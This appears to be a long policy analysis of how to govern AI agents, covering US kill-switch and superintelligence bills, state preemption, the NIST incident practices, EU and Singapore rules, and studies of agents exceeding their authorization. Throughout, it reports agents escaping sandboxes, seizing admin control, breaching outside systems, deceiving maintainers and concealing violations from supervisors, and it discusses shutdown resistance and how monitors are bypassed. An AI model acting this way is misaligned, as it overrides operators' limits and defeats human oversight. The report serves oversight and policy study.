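None of these proposals is law. This Congress ends on January 3, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before January. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune is working with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on a separate bill about catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

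### Whether federal rules should override state law

States have been writing rules while Congress debates, and much of the argument in Washington is about whether a federal law should override them. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within three days, and Congress then sets a limit of 15 days. The state's rule would no longer apply if the federal law barred stricter state rules. But if the federal law set only a minimum standard, developers would still have to report within three days in that state, and most would probably find it easiest to do so everywhere. The strictest state would then set the practice for the country, which many state lawmakers hope for and industry wants to avoid.

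The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, but she hasn't released the full text and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change. Anthropic's draft would override state law in the same three areas. In June, the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its two positions are consistent only if its draft qualifies as a strong law.

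The original FRONTIER Act leaves states more power to regulate agents than the argument suggests, because it keeps state rules for those who deploy or use AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. A state could therefore still limit what a building firm's invoice agent may do, even if it could no longer tell the developer of the underlying model what to publish.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting rules burden small companies most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions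 about how fast people adopt AI.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress but let states handle matters such as fraud. He objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He also has reason to doubt that the federal government would regulate in the states' place. His bill would have required the largest developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, but it died in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

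A federal floor seems better suited to agents while nobody knows which rules work, because states can try stricter ones and Congress can copy those that succeed. Its weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether a state law is stricter. For example, a state might require faster reports from fewer companies, and a court would have to decide whether that protects people more or less than the federal law.

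### The October practices

The most detailed US government advice on agents that exceed their limits is voluntary. On October 16, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't limit the advice to systems smarter than people.

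The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, which can be explicit or implicit, the National Law Review reports. In the summer's cases, Anthropic's test instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the UK institute hadn't told its agents not to deceive people. Because the definition covers implicit limits, neither omission would excuse what the agents did. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, such as an agent's failed attempt to break through an internal system.

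An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection and models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave. If an invoice agent splits a payment in three to get around a limit, that may be a control incident, but if it pays a thief because of a forged email, that is not. The distinction helps investigators because the forged email calls for better protection against attackers, while the split payment calls for a change to the model or its limits. But it makes no difference to a supplier who doesn't get paid, and it is hard to apply to agents that act on one another's messages, as OpenAI's did, because it is unclear whether an agent that proposes an attack to another counts as an "adversarial source".

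The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Operators should define each agent's permitted scope, monitor the model, harness, host machine and network, and plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. They should also test their own monitors by attacking them. When something goes wrong, they should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials the agents obtained and preserve the records. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Both checks are sensible given how much of the Hugging Face investigation relied on AI agents.

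In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing a system that agents had taken over, and agents reached the internet again a day later. For the recovery stage, the practices advise operators to check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it, before restarting anything. That check could have delayed the restart and perhaps prevented the break-in.

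The TechRadar article criticises the document for addressing organisations that train or test agents but neglecting the victims whose systems agents enter. This is only partly fair, because under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the practices offer little to a company that finds an unknown agent on its server. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans further guidance on incidents with autonomous agents and may add a part on malfunctions to its main incident-response guide.

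### The European Union and Singapore

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what people use it for and which model it runs on. An agent that screens job applicants is a high-risk system. Its provider must design it so that a person can oversee and interrupt it, and the employer that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs. An agent that files someone's email usually isn't high-risk, even though it may be able to delete all of that email. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they don't apply yet.

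The Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Like the Kill Switch Act, though, the law largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that escapes onto the internet.

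Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, asks organisations to assess an agent's risks before deployment and limit its access to tools and data accordingly. It also asks them to decide who is responsible for what and to require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. They should test agents, monitor them in use, and tell users what an agent can do and how to supervise it. The framework is voluntary, but the building firm could follow it this month. It fits an ordinary business like this one better than the US shutdown bills do, because no version of the Kill Switch Act would apply to the firm.

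### Speed, foreign rivals and misuse

Lawmaking is slow compared with the speed at which agents act. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after its introduction, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write its standards. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond, so an order that requires three officials to confer will seldom stop an attack in its first hours. The duty to keep a working off switch is therefore probably more valuable than the power to order its use, because a company can use the switch as soon as it detects a problem. A duty stated that generally also stays useful longer than a list of technical settings. Voluntary guidance can supply the details sooner, as the October practices did less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

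A working kill switch may be hard to build. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models can resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. The bill treats such resistance as an incident but can't prevent it. DHS would have to test the switches.

Foreign competition is a more political worry. Lawler told IANS that if the United States slows down while others don't, "We get someone else's AI." But he was arguing against a pause and in favour of his own bill. Preparing an inventory or an incident report takes a large developer very little time. The Kill Switch Act has no exemption for foreign companies, so a Chinese or French developer that sold a large enough system to Americans would face the same duties, although DHS would struggle to inspect it. The worry is a stronger objection to long suspensions, which could drive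 customers to a rival.

The June suspension shows that misuse of such powers is a realistic possibility. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't verify its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so a suspicious reader could see the June order as part of a quarrel. There is no proof of that, and a flaw in a model's safeguards is a legitimate concern, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the quarrel influenced the order.

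Supporters of a shutdown law can argue that this example helps their case, because the government halted two models without any law written for the purpose, and a proper statute would at least require a stated reason, a proportionate order and a report to Congress. But the Kill Switch Act would add a new power without removing the old one, and a company would have to obey before any court heard its case. Anthropic's draft would remove the other routes and require a judge's approval first, at the risk of delay. Congress could combine the two by letting an official order a halt for a few days and requiring a judge's approval to extend it. That would allow a quick response to a real emergency and make it hard to prolong a halt driven by a political grudge.

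A justified shutdown order could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem for businesses that rely on a model, which might include hospitals. The bill would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it mentions slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version as alternatives to shutting it off.

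### Small operators and open models

High thresholds spare small companies from duties they couldn't afford, but a small operator can still do a lot of damage. Ravi's laptop agent booked forty tables, and he would fall well below a $500 million revenue threshold. However, many small operators depend on a large developer. If Ravi's agent uses a model that runs on a big company's servers, that company can suspend his account, and the Kill Switch Act would require it to keep the ability to do so. A rule that covers only a handful of developers can therefore also reach many agents run by small operators.

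This doesn't work for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In August, Lieu defended the urgency of his bill by pointing out that closed models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He was right about the summer's incidents, but people will also run capable open models. The bill asks DHS to consider how a developer releases its weights when deciding which systems to cover. Whatever DHS decides, the developer of an open model can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Once the weights are public, the government can only pursue the people who misuse them, so any limit on the model itself would have to come before its release.

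## The case for not allowing some agents at all

Users, websites, operators and governments can limit an agent that is already running. Some people think certain agents should never be run, because no permission check or off switch would make their risks acceptable. Some of them would rule out any agent that writes and runs its own programs without limits, while others worry about any system more capable than people.

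### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people rise as people hand over more control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. They sort systems into five types by how much the model decides. Applied to the building firm's invoices, the types might look like this:

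| Type | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an invoice for the finance manager |
| Router | Which of two prepared paths to take | It sorts emails into invoices and other mail |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | It fills in the supplier and amount of a payment |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop, using tools that people provide | It works through the whole mailbox |
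| Fully autonomous agent | Anything it can write a program to do | It writes and runs its own payment software |

Suppose the model misreads $640 as $6,400. If the error is in a summary, the manager can compare the figure with the original. If it is in a tool call, the model requests a payment of the wrong amount. A multi-step agent might then move money between accounts to cover the payment, so one error leads to others. An agent that writes programs has no fixed list of possible next actions, and Mitchell and colleagues call inaccuracies at this level "unbounded".

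Security changes most at the last step, when an agent can write its own code. Developers control the code that the other four types can use, so they can, for example, block those agents from contacting outsiders. The fifth type can create a way to contact them that developers didn't foresee, and can perhaps override the controls people put on it.

The paper goes through 14 values in this way. Some risks, such as bias, come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Some benefits grow too, because a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance. Mitchell and colleagues "find no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents and conclude that partly autonomous ones offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles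 heading for North America and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the error by checking one warning system against another.

The evidence for this comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. Nobody measured how often agents at each level cause harm. The general claim also has exceptions, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach as well as how freely it decides. For example, a model that only fills in the amount of a bank transfer is in the middle of the scale, but it could lose more money than an agent writing code in a sealed container.

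The paper's definition of full autonomy could also support two very different bans. Its scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding assistants. But its text defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding assistant in a well-built sandbox. The narrower ban is much easier to defend. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's 2026 study were for software engineering, so many people evidently see a benefit in agents that write code.

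### Which premises the incidents bear on

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues thought it could be unclear whether an agent might devise a way around a guardrail. It is now clear that agents can, because OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and took administrator control of an internal system. They also acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

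Another premise is that actions that look safe individually can cause harm together. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support this. Opening an account, proposing code and writing to a maintainer are all normal on GitHub, but in the tests they combined into an attempt to plant malicious code.

The incidents are weaker evidence on whether risk rises steadily with autonomy. The agents that reached outsiders in these tests could all run code, and nobody ran the same tests with less autonomous agents. Agents below the top level can also fail badly. The inbox agent that Wang and colleagues tested deleted mail without permission even though it could not run code, so a ban on agents that write code would not have prevented the deletions.

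Mitchell and colleagues also want people to keep the ability to say "no" when a system goes wrong. OpenAI's staff had that ability throughout. They saw warnings in May, June and early July, but the tests either continued or restarted. So the ability to stop an agent helps only if somebody recognises when to use it.

### Four different proposals

People who say that some agents shouldn't be allowed may be proposing any of these:

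- **Forbid full autonomy.** The ban applies to how an agent works, whatever its task. An agent could write and run code only within limits that people had set in advance.
- **Forbid certain actions or fields.** The ban applies to what an agent does, however closely people supervise it. A government might forbid agents from choosing targets for weapons, for example, and leave coding agents alone.
- **Require approval before deployment.** No type of agent is ruled out for good, but the developer has to convince an official before releasing one.
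- **Pause until stated safeguards exist.** Everything the pause covers stops at once, including work that would have passed a review, and restarts when someone decides that the safeguards are good enough.

A ban on fully autonomous agents misses dangerous agents with fixed tools. A ban on agents in certain fields can miss a general-purpose agent until someone uses it in one of those fields. Requiring approval can let dangerous agents through if the tests are poor. Without a clear condition for ending, a pause will last as long as whoever controls it wants.

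A person can consistently support one restriction and oppose another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence deserve credit for taking the danger seriously, but called for "a more measured approach".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

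That bill combines several of these proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that a system meets the bill's definition if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

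For other advanced systems, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require its approval. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Work stops immediately on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations.
2. The pause ends once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
3. A company that wants to build or sell advanced AI obtains a charter from the department, and submits a plan before it starts developing a system.
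4. The department monitors the system throughout its life. It can supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.
5. The company needs final approval before it releases the system to the public.
6. The department can order the company to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

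Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, people who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A court could also force a company to dissolve, which the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Approval before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The earlier steps might have helped, since the department would have seen OpenAI's plans and monitored the model during development. A disconnection order would have been of limited use on its own, because OpenAI already believed that its sandbox kept the agents off the public internet. The department would have had to check the connection itself.

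The bill also regulates models more than agents. If the building firm's invoice agent ran on a large enough model, it would depend on federal approval, even though it can't pay more than $2,000 without a person's agreement. Ravi's booking agent could run on a small open model and need no approval under the computing threshold, whatever accounts he connected to it. The threshold makes sense if the main worry is what a very capable model might do, but is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can cause.

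Many of the bill's supporters do have that larger worry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of current development is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues mostly discuss nearer harms, such as a drained bank account or private conversations that an agent makes public, so someone can find their case convincing without accepting Scholz's forecast.

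The condition for ending the pause is odd because it depends on the state of a government department rather than on whether anyone has found a way to keep advanced systems under control. A president who opposed regulation could have the department write weak rules quickly, and a Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by never funding enough staff. These problems may not matter soon, since the bill is still in committee and unlikely to pass.

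A British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, uses a different definition. It would cover systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It lacks government backing, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

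### What OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped

Developers have already stopped some work without a law requiring it. *Path to Astra*, a September post by OpenAI, describes two pauses in reinforcement learning that followed the Hugging Face attack. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

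These measures didn't solve the problem. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and there was no public sign by early October that it had done so.

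OpenAI has also withheld a finished product. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding an agent for the reason this view gives.

Anthropic announced smaller stops on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

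Both companies made these decisions themselves. In early September, according to MeriTalk, Sanders's office complained that AI companies had promised to halt or pause dangerous work but had taken no "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. The complaint was somewhat unfair even then, and looks more so after the shelved release. But the companies also decide when to resume, and outsiders can't check whether the new safeguards are adequate. There is also good reason to doubt that voluntary pauses will last, because a company that withholds a model risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

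### Three deployments compared

Whether an agent should be allowed depends on more than the capability of its model. The same model could run all three of the agents below:

| | Research agent that only reads | Purchasing agent with a cap | Agent with open internet access that can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo its mistakes? | Usually, by correcting its report, but nobody can recall leaked information | Only if the seller or the bank agrees, though the cap limits the loss | Often not |
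| Who else could it harm? | People whose private information it reads, and websites that it overloads | Sellers, and other customers if it buys scarce goods | Anyone with a system or an account online |
| How fast could harm spread? | Slowly, unless it leaks something | As fast as it can place orders, up to the cap | Within minutes, and to many places at once |
| Can someone stop it? | Yes, by closing the program | Yes, by cancelling its payment token | Perhaps not, if it has copied code or credentials elsewhere |
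| What would show that it is reliable? | Checking its reports against their sources | A record of small purchases | Long tests with the same access, which are themselves dangerous |

A research agent is safe only if it has no more permissions than its task requires. The OpenAI agent that used someone else's login token in May was looking for a protein database, a task that seems to require only read access. A safe research agent would therefore have no login credentials. It would also either be limited to a short list of sites or have no access to private information, because an agent can leak information through the web addresses it requests.

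A spending limit of $80 protects Maya when her agent buys headphones. But Ravi's agent needed a limit on the number of bookings, because reservations are often free and a spending limit wouldn't have stopped it from reserving forty tables.

With a cap, we can also say how much evidence is enough. An agent that fails on 1 in 100 purchases, on average, has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So 300 purchases without a failure are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, if those purchases were independent and resembled later ones. If each failure costs at most $80, a failure rate of 1 in 100 costs at most 80 cents per purchase on average. Many people would accept that for the time they save.

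The same calculation doesn't work for the agent with open internet access, because nobody can put an upper limit on the damage a failure could do. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even that rate might be too high if one failure can compromise dozens of companies. Staff may also fail to stop the agent in time to limit the damage. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only an hour but still reached real systems, and the UK AI Security Institute's agents misbehaved for days before staff noticed.

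A sensible rule for allowing deployments would start from the worst thing an agent's permissions let it do. If the user can undo that or bear the loss, a modest record of good behaviour should be enough. If it would harm outsiders who can't undo it, the operator should not be allowed to deploy the agent without first showing that someone can stop it before the damage spreads and that it has kept to its limits with the same kind of access.

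By this rule, the research and purchasing agents are acceptable with the restrictions described above. An agent with unrestricted internet access and the power to run code is not, on the evidence so far. A coding agent in a container with a short list of permitted sites is different, because the worst it can do is much less severe. The rule would therefore forbid fewer agents than a ban on everything that writes and runs code, but it would also forbid some that such a ban would allow, such as an agent with a fixed tool for sending unlimited payments.

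### Lost benefits

Opponents of a ban think it would give up large benefits to avoid uncertain harms. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across most tasks, think it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Some writers expect AGI to be fully autonomous. Others think fully autonomous systems would help researchers understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality.

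Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. Their reply would be stronger if they had shown that agents remain useful under such control. In ordinary use, they often do. A programmer can leave a coding agent running overnight in a container and check the results in the morning, and loses something only when the agent needs a website that isn't on its list of permitted sites. But keeping a person involved could remove most of the benefit when an agent has to respond to events within seconds.

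### Unclear lines

Critics also doubt that anyone could write a ban precise enough to enforce. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives this some support. It says that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people.

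The bill's "precursor characteristics" cause similar trouble. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to deceive people or modify the system's own functions, and Casar said the bill bans systems that display them. In the UK tests, an agent running Mythos 5 invented several identities to deceive a maintainer. If one such episode is enough, the ban would cover a model that already exists. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign that officials should watch for, and a rule based on that would be much milder than a ban.

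The technology blogger Kunal Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks no current system meets the definition of superintelligence, but he has the same worry about precursors. He points out that self-improvement comes in degrees, and that software that automatically tunes a model's settings is already a weak form of it. The sponsors' wording has also shifted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the later announcement requires a system to exceed it across most domains.

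The best way to define which agents to ban is by their permissions rather than their intelligence. An inspector can check whether an agent holds a payment credential, what its spending limit is and which sites it can reach, without having to decide whether it is smarter than a person. This works well for companies that inspectors can visit, but not for someone who runs an open model at home and gives it all their passwords.

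### Rivals who continue

Opponents of a pause say it would let countries that don't pause take the lead. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

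To address this, the bill would have the United States pursue such agreements and, in the meantime, use export controls and work with allies. That may not be enough. If the United States paused for two years and China didn't agree to, American companies could lose their lead and outsiders would still face the risk from Chinese systems. Supporters who expect superintelligence to escape human control can reply that winning the race would offer no protection, since it wouldn't matter much which country built the system first.

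The objection that restrictions would help China is much weaker against a refusal to deploy particular agents. An American bank that won't let an agent make unlimited transfers gives China no obvious advantage, and the bank can still use the same model for other work. Competition between companies is a more realistic problem, because a developer that removes the limits may win customers from one that keeps them. A rule that applied to every developer would address this better than voluntary restraint.

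### Learning only through use

People who favour gradual release argue that nobody can make agents safe by keeping them in a laboratory. Tests leave out much of what agents meet in ordinary use, such as strange requests, old software and people trying to trick them. Summer Yue's agent, for example, failed only when she moved it from a test inbox to her real one. The UK AI Security Institute gave its test agents internet access for a similar reason.

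But operators can learn from use without allowing the riskiest uses. They can release an agent to a few people who have agreed to take part, make its actions reversible, and add permissions one at a time as evidence accumulates. They can also test the agent on a copy of a real system. This approach is slower and will miss some faults that appear only at full scale. However, a copy of Yue's full inbox would probably have been large enough to reveal the fault she encountered without putting any of her mail at risk.

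## Do instructions and human approval hold agents to their limits?

An operator that adds an agent's permissions one at a time needs to know whether the agent will go further than its user wants when no software prevents it. Many ordinary tasks would need few other controls if agents reliably kept to limits stated in words. Misread instructions would also matter much less if human reviewers reliably caught the agent's mistakes. The 2026 experiments are fairly discouraging on both points, although some of their figures are easy to misread.

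### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, 286 tasks that measure how often agents do things their users never authorized. Of these, 44 are each based on a real case from online forums, news reports, legal documents or research papers. The other 242 are variations made by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

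Each task has an "authorization contract", A = (I, C, O):

- I is the instruction, the user's request in ordinary language.
- C is the set of completion criteria. An agent completes the task if it meets at least one of them.
- O is the set of actions outside the authorization. An agent oversteps if it performs at least one of them.

In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the correct fix, but it oversteps if it posts through the user's account. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. A test based only on the answer would count this run as a success.

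Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden actions available to see whether agents would choose them. They designed every task so that an agent could finish it without overstepping. The agent could also message a simulated user, played by a language model. This user agreed to proposals within the task and refused forbidden ones, but volunteered nothing.

The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations attempted all 286 tasks once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the records of these runs. A person who checked 100 of the records agreed with the model's decision on authorization in 97 of them.

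Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, at 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, at 26.6%, both in the same harness and at high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had kept to its limits. A few agents overstepped and still failed. For example, Gemini was asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

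| Runs compared | Share that overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The forbidden action would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| The forbidden action would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| The agent meets a malicious injection | 17.6% |
| The agent meets an ordinary pressure | 23.5% |

The average rate was nearly the same at different levels of reasoning effort, but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. So users can't assume that an agent will be more careful about permission if it reasons for longer.

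Agents held back slightly more often when an action would lose money or expose private data, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12).

More surprisingly, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious injections across 87 matched pairs of tasks (p = 0.002). Ordinary pressures include a vague request, an outdated instruction, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents probably resist injections better because developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a shortcut looks like part of the job. Injections are still a real threat, because agents overstepped in more than one in six of those runs, and an attacker who kept adjusting the planted text would probably succeed more often.

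### Why 19.2% isn't an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each, so their results can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their authorization on ordinary tasks. They also removed the access controls that might have stopped a real agent.

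Other features could make the figure too low. The judge looked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overstep in some other way without affecting the rate. Runs lasted at most five minutes and 35 turns, too short for many problems that build up over a long session, such as a harness dropping the user's conditions when it summarises the session.

The benchmark also tests mainly whether agents infer limits, not whether they obey stated ones. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent from seeing material that revealed the boundary, and their 242 additional tasks could not include new text warning against the forbidden action. The forum user never said "don't post anything". A plain prohibition would probably have helped, as a site's rules and a legal warning did with most of the models in Imperial and colleagues' tests. But it wouldn't have guaranteed obedience,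 since Wang and colleagues' inbox agent sometimes deleted mail even with the user's condition restated.

Even people can disagree about what an instruction allows. In one task, a performer asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human checker thought this exceeded the request, but the judging model thought it was harmless context. A user who cares about such details has to say which ones the AI agent may share.

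Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, for 720 combinations of task and configuration. In 24.3% of them, the agent overstepped at least once in three runs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The gap suggests that the same agents tend to fail on the same tasks, which helps operators because testing can find recurring failures.

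### What users complain about

Complaints from users give a picture of failures outside the laboratory. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent handling a job in a way they hadn't expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, in 23 categories. The most common was an agent that kept running without making progress. Several other categories concern limits:

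| What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious or hard-to-reverse action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These percentages are shares of reported failures. Nobody counted the instructions that agents followed, so the first row doesn't mean that agents ignore 13% of instructions. Dividing 4,367 by 163,487 gives 2.7%, but that isn't a failure rate either, because many posts don't describe a delegated task. The sample leans heavily towards programmers, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a routine success. The model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers found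 in a test sample.

Complaints about agents that ask too little outnumber complaints about agents that ask too much by 276 to 81. The ratio is a poor guide to how often each happens, and so to whether agents should ask more, because people post about a deleted database but seldom about a needless question that took a few seconds to answer.

A survey by Mittal and colleagues gives a better idea of how much each failure matters. They asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. The users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures. They rated serious actions taken without permission among those that are both severe and hard to notice. Across all 23 categories, users tended to expect the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to spot. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the user to step in.

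The same users most often proposed changing their instructions (36% of the remedies they described). They were more likely to propose tighter permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority. That seems sensible, because an agent that ignored one instruction may also ignore a revised one, but it can't use a permission it no longer has.

### Approval requests and fatigue

An approval request gives the user a second chance to stop an action that the instructions failed to prevent. In its August post, NIST warns that relying too heavily on such requests leads to consent fatigue. It compares the problem to an attack on phone logins, in which a criminal who has someone's password triggers repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can lead its user to approve requests by reflex, even without an attacker. NIST adds that reflexive approval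 defeats one purpose of asking, which is to have a person take responsibility for the action.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

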